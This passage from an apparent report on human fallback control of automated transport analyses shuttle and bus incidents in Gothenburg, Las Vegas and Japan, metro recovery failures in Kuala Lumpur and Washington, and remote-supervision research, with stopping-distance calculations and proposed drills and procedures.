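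Two people standing at a green light are a reason to prepare to stop, although some people who commented on the video thought a human driver might also have assumed that the pair were not going to cross. If the shuttle was turning at 10 km/h, an operator with a hand on the button and a one-second response time could have stopped it in about 4 metres. With the full three seconds from the table, it would have travelled almost 10 metres before stopping.

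Grab told AsiaOne that it was reviewing the incident with Singapore's Land Transport Authority and the technology supplier, WeRide, so it was still unclear whether the operator had tried to intervene. A useful review would establish when the girl stepped off the kerb, when the shuttle first detected her, and what the operator was looking at and doing with their hands. If the shuttle had been slowing as usual until the last moment, the operator may have had no earlier sign that it would make a mistake.

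### The Gothenburg collision

Stopping promptly does not always prevent a collision. On 25 May 2026, for example, a tram in Gothenburg, Sweden, ran into the back of a Karsan bus run by the transport company Vy. The bus had been carrying passengers for about an hour.

The most detailed figures come from Vy's internal investigation, which the Swedish transport agency, Transportstyrelsen, released on 26 November. The Machine Record's *A tram ran into the back of Vy's autonomous bus in Gothenburg* summarises it. The bus was in automatic mode when an amphibious tour bus approached from the other direction, and the safety operator pressed the brake lightly to slow down. As the tour bus passed close to the centre line, the automation braked hard from 27 km/h and stopped the bus in 2.84 seconds. A tram travelling at 28 km/h about 12 metres behind hit the bus at about 22 km/h. Nobody was seriously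 hurt, although some passengers went to hospital for a check.

A speed of 27 km/h is 7.5 metres per second, so the mean deceleration was 7.5 ÷ 2.84, or about 2.6 metres per second squared. If the bus braked evenly, it travelled another 10.7 metres before stopping. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the peak deceleration was probably higher.

The tram driver had those 10.7 metres plus the 12-metre gap, or 22.7 metres in all. At 28 km/h, a tram that did not brake would cover this distance in 2.9 seconds. If the tram could brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, it would need 12.1 metres to stop. To stop in time, the driver would have had to react, and the brakes respond, within the remaining 10.6 metres, or about 1.4 seconds. The impact speed suggests that a tram braking at this rate began to slow about 2.3 seconds after the bus did, roughly a second too late.

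Once the automation was braking hard, the safety operator could have done little. To override it, the operator would have had to check the tram behind and judge that the tour bus was no longer a danger, in under three seconds. If that judgement was wrong, the automated bus might have hit the tour bus instead.

The operator had a better opportunity earlier, when the tour bus first came into view. The table compares the actual stop with a gentle one under manual control, on the assumption that braking is even and that the tram begins to brake two seconds after the bus.

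| | Hard stop | Gentle stop |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration of the bus | 2.6 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| Time for the bus to stop | 2.84 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Distance the bus travels | 10.7 m | 28.1 m |
| Distance in which the tram must stop | 22.7 m | 40.1 m |
| Deceleration the tram needs | 4.3 m/s² | 1.2 m/s² |

A gentle stop would have let the tram avoid the collision with much lighter braking, but it was possible only if the operator recognised the danger with at least 28 metres of clear road ahead. A manual driver might also have kept moving slowly past the tour bus, and the tram would then have needed to brake even less.

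*Swedish Transport Authority Halts Gothenburg Autonomous Bus Project* (magyarbusz.info, 2026) reports that Vy had identified this kind of traffic situation in its risk assessments. One of the most important safeguards was for the safety operator to take control, but Vy's investigation found that this did not happen. The operator's light braking evidently left the automation active, since the automation then braked hard. The operator may have thought that slowing the bus was enough, or may have meant to take over a moment later.

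Operators who are told only to take over in critical situations have to recognise each one in time. It would have been more useful for Vy to tell operators to take manual control whenever a wide vehicle approached on that street and a tram was less than 20 metres behind. With the same two-second delay and tram braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, the tram would have needed a gap of about 17 metres to avoid the bus. But operators would have to know that the tram was there. In Linköping, operators missed more than half of the necessary looks to the rear, so a display of the gap behind might work better than another instruction.

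The companies and the authorities drew different conclusions from the collision. Karsan, the manufacturer, says in Sustainable Bus' *Karsan autonomous bus involved in Gothenburg tram collision* that its system worked as designed and the tram was following too closely. Vy also thought the tram had probably left too small a gap, but accepted that the hard braking may have disrupted traffic. Karsan may be right about the tram, but a company operating on a street shared with trams has to expect some trams to follow closely.

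Transportstyrelsen withdrew Vy's permit. *Norge blir först i Europa med förarlös buss* (Staunstrup, 2026) reports that the agency had already found weaknesses in how the bus drove and in the safety operator's ability and opportunity to intervene. Vy had made changes, but the agency concluded from the collision that the risks remained. The regional transport authority, Västtrafik, later ended this part of the trial. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Göteborg gir opp selvkjørende buss* reports that its project leader said traffic in central Gothenburg was too complex for the technology as it stood.

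Norway's road authority decided that the collision did not change the risks in Stavanger, where it had approved the same model without a safety operator. The two decisions may be consistent. Vy's safety case in Gothenburg relied on an operator taking over in certain situations, and the collision was direct evidence that the operator might fail to do so. The Stavanger approval could not rely on anyone at the wheel, although control centre staff have to approve manoeuvres such as overtaking.

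### When an automatic stop is safer

In Las Vegas on 8 November 2017, a Navya shuttle also stopped as designed, and a truck reversing into an alley ahead then hit it. This time the attendant had 11 seconds to act. The shuttle was carrying seven passengers on its first day of passenger service. According to the NTSB, it detected the truck at 45 metres, began to slow at 30 metres and was programmed to stop 3 metres from any obstacle.

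The attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution when the shuttle was 3.1 metres from the truck and almost stationary. The truck kept moving. The attendant and passengers waved at its driver, and the attendant hit the window with his palm. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's right front tyre struck it. No one was injured, and the damage was minor.

The controller that operated the horn and allowed manual driving was in a storage space at one end of the cabin. The attendant told investigators he had considered moving the shuttle by hand but had very little time. He also said that manual mode was not meant for emergencies, which matched company policy. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's reversing and his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away. It also found that a contributing factor was that the attendant was not in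 a position to take manual control.

If the attendant had been holding the controller, he could probably have sounded the horn within a second or two. If the driver had not responded, the attendant might still have had time to reverse. The gap of about 3 metres closed in 11 seconds, and at that average speed, moving back 2 metres would have gained about seven seconds. He would first have had to check behind the shuttle and restart the motor, which the emergency stop turned off. After the collision, the operating company, Keolis, told attendants to take out the controller at the start of each trip and keep it available.

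An automatic stop is the safer choice when the danger is ahead and only a few seconds away, because a person would still be deciding what to do. It creates a new hazard when a vehicle behind can't stop in time, when something is moving towards the stopped vehicle, or when the vehicle stops on tram tracks or in a junction. A hard stop can also throw standing passengers to the floor.

| Situation | Safer first response | What the operator does next |
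|---|---|---|
| A person steps out two seconds ahead | Automatic hard stop | Checks the passengers and the traffic behind |
| The shuttle loses its position on a quiet street | Automatic gentle stop | Reports the fault and keeps the shuttle stationary |
| A wide vehicle approaches and a tram is close behind | Early manual control and gentle braking | Waits for both to pass before returning to automatic mode |
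| A truck reverses towards the stopped shuttle | Horn | Looks behind, then reverses by hand |
| The shuttle stops across tram tracks | Immediate warning to the tram control room | Drives clear, or gets the passengers out if it won't move |

The difficult cases are those where the automation brakes hard for something that may not be dangerous. When a tram is close behind and the object ahead is some distance away, the automation could brake gently at first to reduce the risk of the tram hitting the bus. But if the object turns out to be a person, braking gently at first lengthens the stopping distance, by as much as 3.75 metres if hard braking is delayed by half a second at 27 km/h. A company that cannot accept either risk should choose a different route or separate its buses from the trams.

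Stopping also does little to protect a shuttle from vehicles that come from the side. In Gothenburg in 2021, a pickup truck reversed out of a parking space into another Navya shuttle, which was travelling at about 16 km/h. The Machine Record's *A reversing pickup hit Keolis's Navya autonomous shuttle* reports that the safety operator stopped the shuttle manually and nobody was injured.

### Recording who was driving

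After an incident, a company needs to know quickly whether the automation or a person was in control. On 27 February 2026, the right front wheel of a shuttle bus hit the kerb of a central reservation near Shin-Kiba station in Tokyo. Neither the driver nor the two passengers were hurt. Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *シャトルバス（自動運転機能レベル２搭載）の接触事故の発生について* (2026), issued the same day, said officials were still investigating whether the bus had been in automatic or manual mode.

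After a Tokyo shuttle bus with autonomous functions struck a median-strip curb and scratched a wheel, the city replaced the buses on the route with ordinary ones. It also postponed a separate trial due to start on 1 March because that trial used the same type of system, according to The Machine Record's *A Tokyo Metropolitan Government autonomous-function shuttle bus struck a median-strip curb*.

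A similar accident happened in Komatsu, on Japan's west coast, on 13 May 2026, when a bus hit a kerb outside the railway station. Komatsu City's *自動運転バスの縁石との接触事故の発生と今後の対応について* (2026), published the next day, reported that the bus was in automatic mode and that its automated steering had responded late. Komatsu had an extra day to check its data, so the difference between the two notices does not prove that its bus had a better recorder. The technology company Tier IV was involved in both services, which suggests that a day may be long enough to establish which mode a bus was in.

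Establishing which mode the bus was in is only the first step in an investigation. Komatsu City's *自動運転バスの縁石との接触事故の調査結果及び運行再開について* (2026) describes how investigators analysed the logs, inspected the steering from the wheel to the tyres, and re-enacted the accident at the depot and at the station. The city announced the return of the service on 28 July. Three weeks later, a bus with 11 passengers hit a kerb near the entrance to the same bus station, again in automatic mode. The city reported no injuries and began another investigation.

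These buses ran at Level 2, so their drivers were responsible for correcting the automation. Near a kerb, they may have little time to do so. A bus travelling at 15 km/h, 30 centimetres from the kerb, would touch the kerb 1.4 seconds after veering 3 degrees towards it. A driver might need most of that time to notice that the bus had left its usual line.

The automation mode also does not settle who is legally responsible. At the Tokyo Paralympic village in 2021, an automated Toyota bus struck a visually impaired athlete. Jiji Press' *選手村事故、書類送検 自動運転バス操作のトヨタ社員* (2022) reports that the bus was running at Level 2 and that police blamed the employee operating it, found no fault in the vehicle and referred the case to prosecutors. Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) published a separate official inquiry, *自動運転車事故調査報告書* (2023), which aimed to find causes and prevent similar accidents without assigning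 blame. Both kinds of inquiry need a record of more than the automation mode.

| Data to record | Question the data can answer |
|---|---|
| Mode, the time of each change, and whether a person or the system made it | Who was in control? |
| The operator's braking, steering and button presses | Did the operator intervene, and did this change the mode? |
| The system's commands and the vehicle's actual movements | Was the command wrong, or did the vehicle respond late? |
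| Alarms and the mode shown on the display | What did the operator have reason to believe? |
| Video ahead, behind and inside | What could the operator see, and where were their hands? |

All of these records need synchronised timestamps. In Gothenburg, a one-second mismatch between the brake log and the video could change the conclusion about whether the operator pressed the brake before or after the tour bus moved towards the centre line.

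The recorder must also save the period around an incident. Two computers on the Las Vegas shuttle recorded its mode and sensor data and could store at least 12 hours of it. A separate camera saved video only when something like hard braking triggered it, and the attendant happened to do so by hitting the window. If he had only waved, it might have saved nothing before the slow impact. Operators should have a button that marks an event and protects the data, and staff should copy the files before the vehicle returns to service.

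Keeping the data helps little if nobody explains it. The Machine Record's *An incident with Vy's autonomous bus on Underåsgatan in Gothenburg* describes an incident during a test drive in October 2025, seven months before the tram collision. Vy asked its software supplier, Adastec, whether the bus would be safe to operate after a sensor mount had been replaced. The version of the report that Transportstyrelsen released doesn't describe what happened, and its column for Adastec's answers is empty. A company should require written answers to such questions before passengers board.

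### Checks and drills before service

The incidents suggest several checks that a company can carry out in a day or two. The pass marks below are illustrative.

| Part | Check | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Stop control | Operators press it on a signal from their normal position, with passengers standing nearby | Within one second, 20 times out of 20 |
| Horn and manual controller | Operators use both after the shuttle has stopped | Horn within 2 seconds, movement within 8 |
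| Alarms | Staff trigger each alarm at the vehicle's normal operating speed | At least 2.7 seconds of warning at 13 km/h, or 4.2 seconds at 40 km/h |
| Mode display | Operators name the mode after each change, and after a light touch on the brake | Correct 20 times out of 20 |
| Data recording | Staff find the mode and the operator's actions at a chosen second | Within one hour |

The alarms for "take over now" and "the vehicle is stopping" should sound clearly different. An operator who confuses them might brake hard during what would have been a gentle automated stop, with a tram close behind. The mode check should include a light touch on the brake, because designers have to choose whether that touch ends automatic mode. Either choice can work, but operators need to know which one applies and see it on the display.

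Four drills cover failures that the earlier scenario set does not include:

- **Vehicle behind.** In a simulator, a tram follows the bus at 12 metres while a wide vehicle approaches. The operator should take over early and slow gently. In some runs there is no tram, so that operators have to look behind instead of learning a routine.
- **Sudden swerve.** On an empty track, an instructor makes the vehicle veer at low speed without warning. The operator should stop it before it leaves a marked lane.
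- **Reversing truck.** The shuttle has stopped and a soft dummy truck moves towards it. The operator should sound the horn, look behind and reverse.
- **Failed handover.** The operator presses the buttons for automatic mode, but the instructor has blocked the change. The operator should notice from the display that the vehicle is still in manual mode before letting go of the controls.

The swerve drill tests the vehicle as much as the operator. If experienced operators repeatedly leave the lane, the company should limit the steering or reduce the speed, because more practice is unlikely to make them fast enough. Most operators should be able to succeed in the failed-handover drill every time, so if one fails, the company should make the display clearer or provide more training.

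A few successful runs are weak evidence of reliability. An operator with only a 74% chance of success on each run would still succeed ten times in a row about one time in twenty. Thirty successes in a row would give reasonable confidence that the true rate was above 90%. Most companies don't have time for 30 swerves per operator on a track, but they could combine a handful of track runs with repeated simulator runs, spread over the quarterly training sessions. They should record how long each step took as well as whether the operator succeeded. For example, a holster could solve the problem if an operator consistently notices the fault in half a second but needs two more seconds to find the controller.

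## Returning metro trains to manual control

A metro train normally stops when its automation fails, and the serious risks begin when someone moves it again. A shuttle operator can look along the street before driving off, but a metro driver in a curved tunnel may not see the next train until it is too late to stop. A safe takeover therefore requires both good driving and good communication with a controller who knows where the other trains are.

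### How the driver's task changes at GoA2

Mattias Holmgren analysed this change task by task in the *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, which also covers the Dutch simulation. Researchers observed crews on Sweden's Iron Ore Line, where drivers control the trains themselves (GoA1). They then used published research to predict how the work would change if automatic train operation (ATO) controlled the speed (GoA2).

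| Task | Driver's work at GoA1 | Driver's work at GoA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting, braking and stopping at stations | Operates the controls | Checks that ATO is working and overrides it if necessary |
| Recovering from small delays | Adjusts the speed | Watches ATO recalculate the speed |
| Slippery rails | Accelerates gently and brakes early | Watches ATO limit the braking force, and takes over if it fails |
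| Monitoring | Divides attention between the track and the instruments | Watches the instruments more and the track less |
| Unexpected events | Responds while already in control | Notices the problem, overrides ATO, then responds |

Drivers at GoA2 make fewer decisions but must still make those that matter most for safety. The analysis predicts lower vigilance, over-reliance, loss of skill and slower responses to failures. Poor displays could also cause mode confusion, and drivers who distrust the automation may be reluctant to use it. As a safeguard, the train brakes automatically if it enters a zone where ATO cannot operate and the driver does not take over.

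These predictions concern a main-line railway, and Holmgren recommends checking them through expert workshops or field observations. The Swedish drivers deal with level crossings, animals and snow-blocked points, most of which are rare on a metro. Metro drivers stop far more often, so they may have less time to get bored between stations, but they have to stop accurately each time.

### Permission to move

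Washington's Metrorail has detailed rules for driving without full automation. Its signalling system sends each train "speed commands", which set its maximum speed at each point on the line. If the commands drop to zero, the train brakes to a stop. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), which oversees the system's safety, quotes the rules for moving again in two 2026 inspection reports, *Rail Vehicle Operators Entering Stop-and-Proceed Mode Inspection* and *Automatic Train Protection (ATP) Cut Out Inspection*.

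| Way of driving | Protection that remains | What the driver needs |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, with speed commands | The system enforces speed limits and keeps trains apart | A controller's permission to change mode |
| Stop-and-proceed, without speed commands | The driver's eyes and a section of track that the controller keeps clear | Permission, a clear section and a limit of 15 mph |
| Automatic protection switched off | The same, but the train will not stop by itself for a hazard | Permission, a section reserved for one train, normally a limit of 15 mph, and no passengers beyond the next station |

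The low speed gives the driver a chance to stop within the distance they can see. A train braking at 1 metre per second squared needs about 22 metres to stop from 15 mph and about 200 metres from 45 mph, not counting the driver's reaction time.

On 18 February 2026, four trains lost their speed commands at Capitol South station, and their drivers had to switch off automatic protection. The controller told the first driver to unload the passengers, reserved the track and set the 15 mph limit. Over the next half-hour, the controller reserved the track for the other three trains but set no speed limit, and their passengers stayed on board. Even perfect driving would not have made those three trips as safe as the rules intended.

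The wording of the rules may have contributed. The 15 mph limit applies "unless otherwise authorized", so a driver who is not told of a limit cannot tell whether the controller has lifted it or forgotten it. One rule requires a section reserved for a single train, but another also accepts the weaker protection used for stop-and-proceed.

Drivers also sometimes move trains without asking. WMSC's *Improper Vehicle Movement At or Near Shady Grove Station and Union Station* (2026) describes a train running several minutes early on 28 March 2025. The controller, working alone while a colleague took a break, could not reach the driver by radio and removed the train's speed commands to slow it down. The train stopped just before Union Station. Eleven seconds later the driver switched from ATO to manual, and after another six seconds the train was moving. It travelled 666 feet (203 metres) without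 speed commands, and the driver had not checked for a train ahead.

The driver knew the rule but was on the last trip of the shift and impatient with the busy radio channel. Metrorail gave the probable cause as "complacency and disregard of established procedures", which leaves out the controller's part. Removing the speed commands in this way was not standard practice, and the controller had not been trained to use alternatives such as holding the train at a station with its doors open. Skill loss is an unlikely explanation, since the driver handled the controls well enough to stop at the correct marker.

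At Shady Grove two days earlier, a staff member told a driver leaving the yard to "contact" but did not say whom. The driver called the terminal supervisor twice, but the supervisor was not yet on duty. The driver then continued towards a platform where another train was standing, without calling the control centre. WMSC found that Metrorail had no comprehensive procedure for times when the supervisor's post was unstaffed.

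### The Kelana Jaya collision

On 24 May 2021, two trains collided in a tunnel on Kuala Lumpur's driverless Kelana Jaya line. The sequence of events below comes from Bernama's *Technical problems, communication failure behind LRT collision, says transport minister* and a Malay Mail report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:26 p.m. | One of Train 40's two on-board computers fails. The passengers get off at the next station, and the empty train later heads for the depot in automatic mode. |
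| 8:13 p.m. | The second computer fails, and the control centre can no longer control the train. |
| After 8:13 p.m. | A hostler, who drives trains manually when necessary, receives an order to take it to Dang Wangi, the nearest station, and restore automatic mode there. |
| | The train goes north towards Gombak instead of south towards the depot. |
| | Train 81, with 213 passengers, waits at KLCC station for about ten minutes to protect Train 40. It then receives clearance to leave, although nobody has accurate confirmation that Train 40 is back in automatic mode. |
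| 8:33 p.m. | The trains collide between Kampung Baru and KLCC. |

More than 60 passengers were seriously injured, and six of them went into intensive care.

Internal investigators initially blamed human error. The hostler drove the wrong way, but Transport Minister Wee Ka Siong said the hostler had done so unintentionally and that there was too little information about track section numbers. Periodic reports to the control centre should have revealed the mistake. A rule to stop and report after the first 100 metres could have exposed it within half a minute, since a train at 15 km/h covers that distance in 24 seconds.

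Train 40 was going the wrong way, but Train 81 was safe from it as long as Train 81 stayed at KLCC, and the hostler did not control when Train 81 was released. The investigation found that the hostler and control-centre staff had disregarded critical procedures. Isham Ishak, the ministry official who led it, said there should have been a checklist, and that staff needed a procedure everyone understood because this failure was so rare. Retraining only the hostler would not have prevented the control centre from releasing another train too early.

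The findings that Wee and Isham presented do not support skill loss as a cause. They concern direction, communication and confirmation, and do not suggest that the hostler had trouble controlling the train's speed or brakes. But they do not rule out that staff had forgotten procedures, which people tend to forget sooner than they lose manual control skills. To check this, the committee would have needed to find out when the hostler and the controllers had last practised recovering a failed train, and how well they had done it.

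Failures can also affect a whole line at once. In October 2025, a cable theft disrupted the signalling on Kuala Lumpur's Putrajaya line. Malay Mail (2025) reports that all the trains returned to automatic mode only after overnight repairs. In such a failure, the control centre may have to keep track of many manually driven trains instead of one.

### Washington's station overruns

Metrorail used ATO routinely until a fatal collision in 2009. WTOP's *How do Metro trains transition from manual to automatic modes* (2024) reports that investigators found ATO had not caused the collision. Drivers nevertheless controlled the trains manually for the next 15 years. ATO returned to the Red Line on 15 December 2024, to the Green and Yellow lines on 23 May 2025, and to the rest of the system in June.

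Trains then began to overrun stations more often, which means they passed the marker where they should stop and could not serve the platform properly. If a train overruns, passengers may be unable to get out safely in an emergency, and the train could hit someone working on the track beyond the station. WMSC's *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025) reports 538 overruns from 1 January to 29 October 2025, almost two a day. The same period of 2024, when driving was mostly manual, had 111, or about one every three days. The effect of ATO may be larger than these totals suggest, because most lines still ran manually for the first five months of 2025.

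Metrorail's own figures make the problem look smaller. *Automatic Train Operations Update* (Sundaram, 2025) reports that 99.98% of 1,158,288 automatic stops on the Red Line were at the correct marker. The two sets of figures are compatible, because even a very low failure rate produces many failures over a million stops. The percentage is useful for judging how accurately trains stop, but the count is needed to see how often staff have to deal with an overrun.

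Metrorail identified two potential causes of the early overruns, both involving buttons in the cab: ATO Stop and Station Stop Cancel. WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025) describes the new instructions Metrorail issued on 31 December 2024. Drivers were not to press Station Stop Cancel, and were to press ATO Stop only if the train lost its programmed station stop or was travelling faster than 20 mph at a marker labelled "150ft" or "20".

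The second instruction leaves little time to hesitate. If the marker is 150 feet before the stopping point, a train passing it at 20 mph has to brake at about 0.9 metres per second squared. If braking starts two seconds later, this rises to 1.4. The driver has to recognise when a train is approaching too fast, without interrupting a normal automatic stop.

The 7000-series trains had seldom run under automatic train operation (ATO) before it was introduced across the system. By March 2026, WMSC (2026) listed the trains' braking characteristics, software, track conditions and operational factors as contributing causes. During a test of new software in November 2025, a train stopped after detecting an error in its distance to McPherson Square station. On the return trip, it stopped halfway along the platform there. The drivers' braking skill did not cause either of these misplaced stops.

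Two facts make it doubtful that skill loss caused the rise in overruns. The rise began as soon as ATO returned, when drivers had just come from full-time manual driving, and 119 of the 133 overruns on the Red Line by late January 2025 happened in automatic mode. Inadequate training on a new task better explains why drivers used the buttons at the wrong time. The other 14 overruns could include some poor manual driving, but judging whether 14 is unusually high would require the number of manual stops.

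Metrorail could test for skill loss directly, since it already downloads train data after every overrun. It could compare overruns per 10,000 manual stops between drivers who had driven manually in the past week and drivers who had not done so for two months. It would also need reliable results from their initial training. WMSC's *Train Operator Certification Order* (2024) found that Metrorail had certified drivers whose records did not show that they had attempted or passed all the requirements. If one of these drivers later performed badly, Metrorail might not know whether they had lost the skill or never had it.

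### What Metrorail changed

Metrorail gave drivers new instructions and, in March 2025, started sending staff to ride with them. In May it disabled the Station Stop Cancel button on its older trains, which is more reliable than telling drivers not to press it. WMSC also required Metrorail to disable the button on the 7000-series before introducing ATO on the remaining lines. WMSC's *Arlington Cemetery Train Approach Speed Adjustment* (2025) describes how engineers reduced the permitted approach speed at one problem station.

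By June 2025, overruns on the Red Line had fallen 70% from their initial level. The Green and Yellow lines had 25 overruns in their first ten days of ATO, compared with 40 on the Red Line, according to WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive on Green and Yellow* (2025). WMSC partly credited lessons from the Red Line. But overruns increased again after Metro introduced ATO on the remaining lines, according to WMSC's annual report (2026).

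Improvement since then has been slow. In May 2026, Metrorail was expanding a trial of new software from 32 to 64 railcars, and WMSC (2026) recorded that a complete solution would take time. Overruns fell between April and May but were still the most common type of safety notification, according to minutes of the June meeting (WMSC, 2026). The software was helping, but the commissioners did not expect it to prevent every overrun.

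ATO may reduce a more dangerous error, passing a red signal without permission. Sundaram reports that no train did this on the Red Line in the first six months after ATO returned, compared with three on lines with manual driving. Three events are too few to establish a benefit. The whole system had 12 such events in 2025 and 11 in the first half of 2026. WMSC calls the 2026 rate statistically higher, but if the underlying rate had stayed the same, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

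Near West Falls Church in February 2026, a driver was exceeding the 15 mph limit with automatic protection switched off. Near Huntington in March, a driver entered stop-and-proceed mode without permission. WMSC checked seven uses of stop-and-proceed in June and found that one driver had not obtained permission. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often drivers skip this step, but they show that the problem continued.

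### Do metros require regular manual driving?

Metrorail appears to have no published rule requiring each driver to complete a minimum amount of manual driving, but drivers still get some practice. WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation Violations* (2024) lists situations in which Metrorail's draft plan kept manual driving, including slippery rails, work crews on the track, yard movements and single-tracking, when trains in both directions share one track. In WMSC's *Single Tracking Automatic Train Operation Inspection* (2025), all five trains switched to manual before entering a single-tracking section, and staff used the correct radio procedure.

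Drivers probably get uneven amounts of this practice, because one who works in bad weather or during engineering work may drive manually for hours while a colleague on another shift does so very little. Metrorail could count each driver's manual station stops and schedule extra ones for anyone below a minimum. Driving in the yard is less useful practice, because moving an empty train slowly does not teach a driver to stop accurately at a platform from normal speed.

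Manila's LRT Line 2 has regular refresher courses instead. LRTA's *3rd Session Refresher Course for Train Operations Division (TOD) Personnel* (2026) describes a four-hour session that covered reverse running, running against traffic and stopping markers, as well as pay and benefits. The first three topics are relevant to a failure like the one in Kuala Lumpur. The session took place in a conference room, so it could refresh staff's knowledge of procedures but gave no practice at the controls.

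There is no clear evidence that most metros do either of these things. The need for planned practice will grow where trains have no regular driver. The Associated Press's *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026) reports that Washington officials have advanced a plan that could let computers fully control one line. If that happens, the staff who recover failed trains may drive manually only in training and emergencies.

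### A fallback procedure

The following procedure combines Metrorail's rules with checks that address the failures in Kuala Lumpur and Washington. A metro operator would need to adapt the procedure to its signalling system and test it in a simulator.

1. **Protect the train.** The controller holds every train that could reach it and blocks the routes into the section.
2. **Establish its position and direction.** The driver reads a marker outside the cab and states which way the train will move. The controller compares this with the control-room display.
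3. **Give permission.** The controller states the direction, the end point and the speed limit, and says where passengers must get off. The driver repeats all of it.
4. **Confirm the mode.** The driver reads the mode from the display and says whether automatic protection is on.
5. **Check the first movement.** The driver stops at the next marker and reports it. If it is not the one the controller expected, the train stays there.
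6. **Keep reporting.** The driver reports at agreed markers and again at the end point.
7. **Restore normal service.** The driver confirms that the train is back in automatic mode, and the controller checks that it is responding. A second person verifies both before anyone releases the trains that are waiting.

| Event | Check that could have broken the chain |
|---|---|
| Train 40 goes the wrong way | Comparing the first marker with the expected one |
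| Train 81 leaves KLCC too early | A second person confirms Train 40's position and mode |
| Three trains leave Capitol South without a speed limit | The controller reads the full permission to every driver, and the driver asks about anything missing |
| A driver moves without permission near Union Station | The train needs a code that only the controller can issue |
| A driver gets no answer at Shady Grove | The permission names a contact and a backup |

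Requiring the controller to read out a new code each time would be a stronger barrier than another reminder, because the driver could not skip the call. A Metrorail driver already enters a number to release the brakes in stop-and-proceed mode, but near Union Station the driver did this without contacting anyone. With the new code, a radio failure could leave a train full of passengers in a tunnel, so the driver would need a separate telephone link.

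A link that carries drivers' requests to the control centre would be particularly important in Washington, where Metrorail lacks a reliable radio system and has too few controllers, according to WMSC's annual report. A driver who cannot get through has to wait without knowing whether anyone has noticed the train. A light in the cab showing that the control centre has received a driver's request might make drivers less likely to move without permission.

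Metrorail could also have trouble providing the second person in step 7. In December 2025, it combined the work of two controllers into one position for the tracks west of Courthouse station. One controller now both sets the routes and talks to the drivers on that section, so an operations manager or a controller from another desk would have to make the final check before a waiting train could leave.

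## Supervising several vehicles from a control room

A remote supervisor of shuttles or buses has to understand a street from camera images, often while other vehicles are waiting for help, whereas a metro controller can usually rely on the signalling system to show where the trains are. How many vehicles one person can supervise depends on what kind of help the vehicles need and how often several need it at once.

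### Assistance or driving?

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) proposes distinguishing remote assistance from remote driving by what the vehicle does with the supervisor's input, rather than by whether the supervisor uses a mouse or a steering wheel. It divides the automation's work into sensing, planning and acting. If the vehicle uses the input only for sensing or planning, the supervisor is providing remote assistance and the automation is still driving. If the input goes directly to the controllers or to the steering, motor and brakes, the supervisor is driving remotely.

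Suppose a shuttle stops because it mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, and the supervisor presses an accelerator pedal. If the software treats this as confirmation that it is safe to continue and then drives on by itself, the supervisor has given assistance rather than driven the shuttle.

Shi and colleagues do not treat monitoring as a third type of remote operation, alongside remote driving and remote assistance, because people can monitor effectively only if they know what they are looking for. A remote driver has to monitor throughout. A remote assistant need not watch a vehicle that stays within its operational design domain, but must watch it after directing it outside that domain. If the assistant marks an area as clear, for example, the automation may ignore an object it had detected there, and can no longer be relied on to avoid a collision. The assistant may therefore need to watch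 the vehicle for another minute after spending ten seconds answering a question.

SAE's definition of a remote driver can include someone inside the vehicle who is not in the driver's seat and does not use the built-in controls. A safety operator steering a shuttle with a handheld controller might therefore count as a remote driver. In this section, "remote supervisor" always means someone in a control room.

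### What a supervisor cannot sense

The table gives examples of how missing cues affect each activity. Some systems restore some of these cues, for instance by transmitting street sounds.

| Missing or weaker cue | Monitoring | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Does not feel hard braking | Does not feel a wheel hit the kerb after giving clearance | Cannot feel speed or braking force |
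| Sound | Misses a passenger's shout | Misses an approaching siren before giving clearance | Also loses the sounds that indicate speed |
| Depth | Cannot easily judge how closely the shuttle passed a cyclist | Misjudges a gap when drawing a path | Misjudges where the vehicle will stop |
| Peripheral view | Sees only what the cameras show | Misses someone approaching from outside the picture | Loses sight of a kerb or stop marker beside the vehicle |
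| Up-to-date picture | Learns of an event slightly late | Approves a manoeuvre after the scene has changed | Makes every correction late |

The clearest evidence on these losses comes from main-line rail. *Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2025) describes 92 runs between Hengelo and Enschede in the Netherlands, in which train drivers controlled a train from an office in Utrecht, 116 kilometres away, with a safety driver on board. The control desk had no sound from the train, and several drivers accidentally reached 132 km/h where the limit was 125. They said this was because they lacked the physical sensations they normally used to judge speed.

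The cameras did not cover the area to the front right of the train, so the stop marker disappeared from view as the train approached it. The average stopping error was only 0.3 metres, but this figure is misleading because stops short of the marker and stops past it cancelled out. Some stops were more than 20 metres out. A company should average the size of the errors, regardless of direction.

The video usually reached the control room 150 to 200 milliseconds late, with occasional delays of up to 1.2 seconds. A bus at 40 km/h travels 2.2 metres in 200 milliseconds and 13.3 metres in 1.2 seconds. A shuttle at 13 km/h travels 0.7 and 4.3 metres in the same times. The supervisor's command also takes time to reach the vehicle.

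Delay limits from rail research may be too long for street vehicles. *Training guidelines, operational guidelines and instructions, training material* (Braakman, van Schadewijk and Lammers, 2025) summarises a Dutch simulator study that found no serious effect on train driving with delays of up to 600 milliseconds, and a Swiss study that recommended a maximum of 500 milliseconds. A bus at 40 km/h travels 6.7 metres in 600 milliseconds, so with that delay it could hit a pedestrian it would otherwise have stopped for.

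Delay is less dangerous in remote assistance, provided the vehicle still checks the path. If a child steps out after the supervisor gives clearance, the automation can keep the vehicle stopped. In remote driving, the vehicle also needs a safe response to a lost connection. The Dutch train braked automatically after losing its connection for more than two seconds. A bus at 40 km/h would travel 22 metres in two seconds, so a remotely driven bus would need a shorter limit or a much lower speed.

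### An evaluation of a workplace

The German Aerospace Center tested a workplace for remote assistance in a simulation. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance*, analysed results from 34 people aged 23 to 31, all with the kind of technical qualifications German law requires for the job. Three of the workplace's seven screens showed video, and the others were for requests, vehicle details, a map and touch controls.

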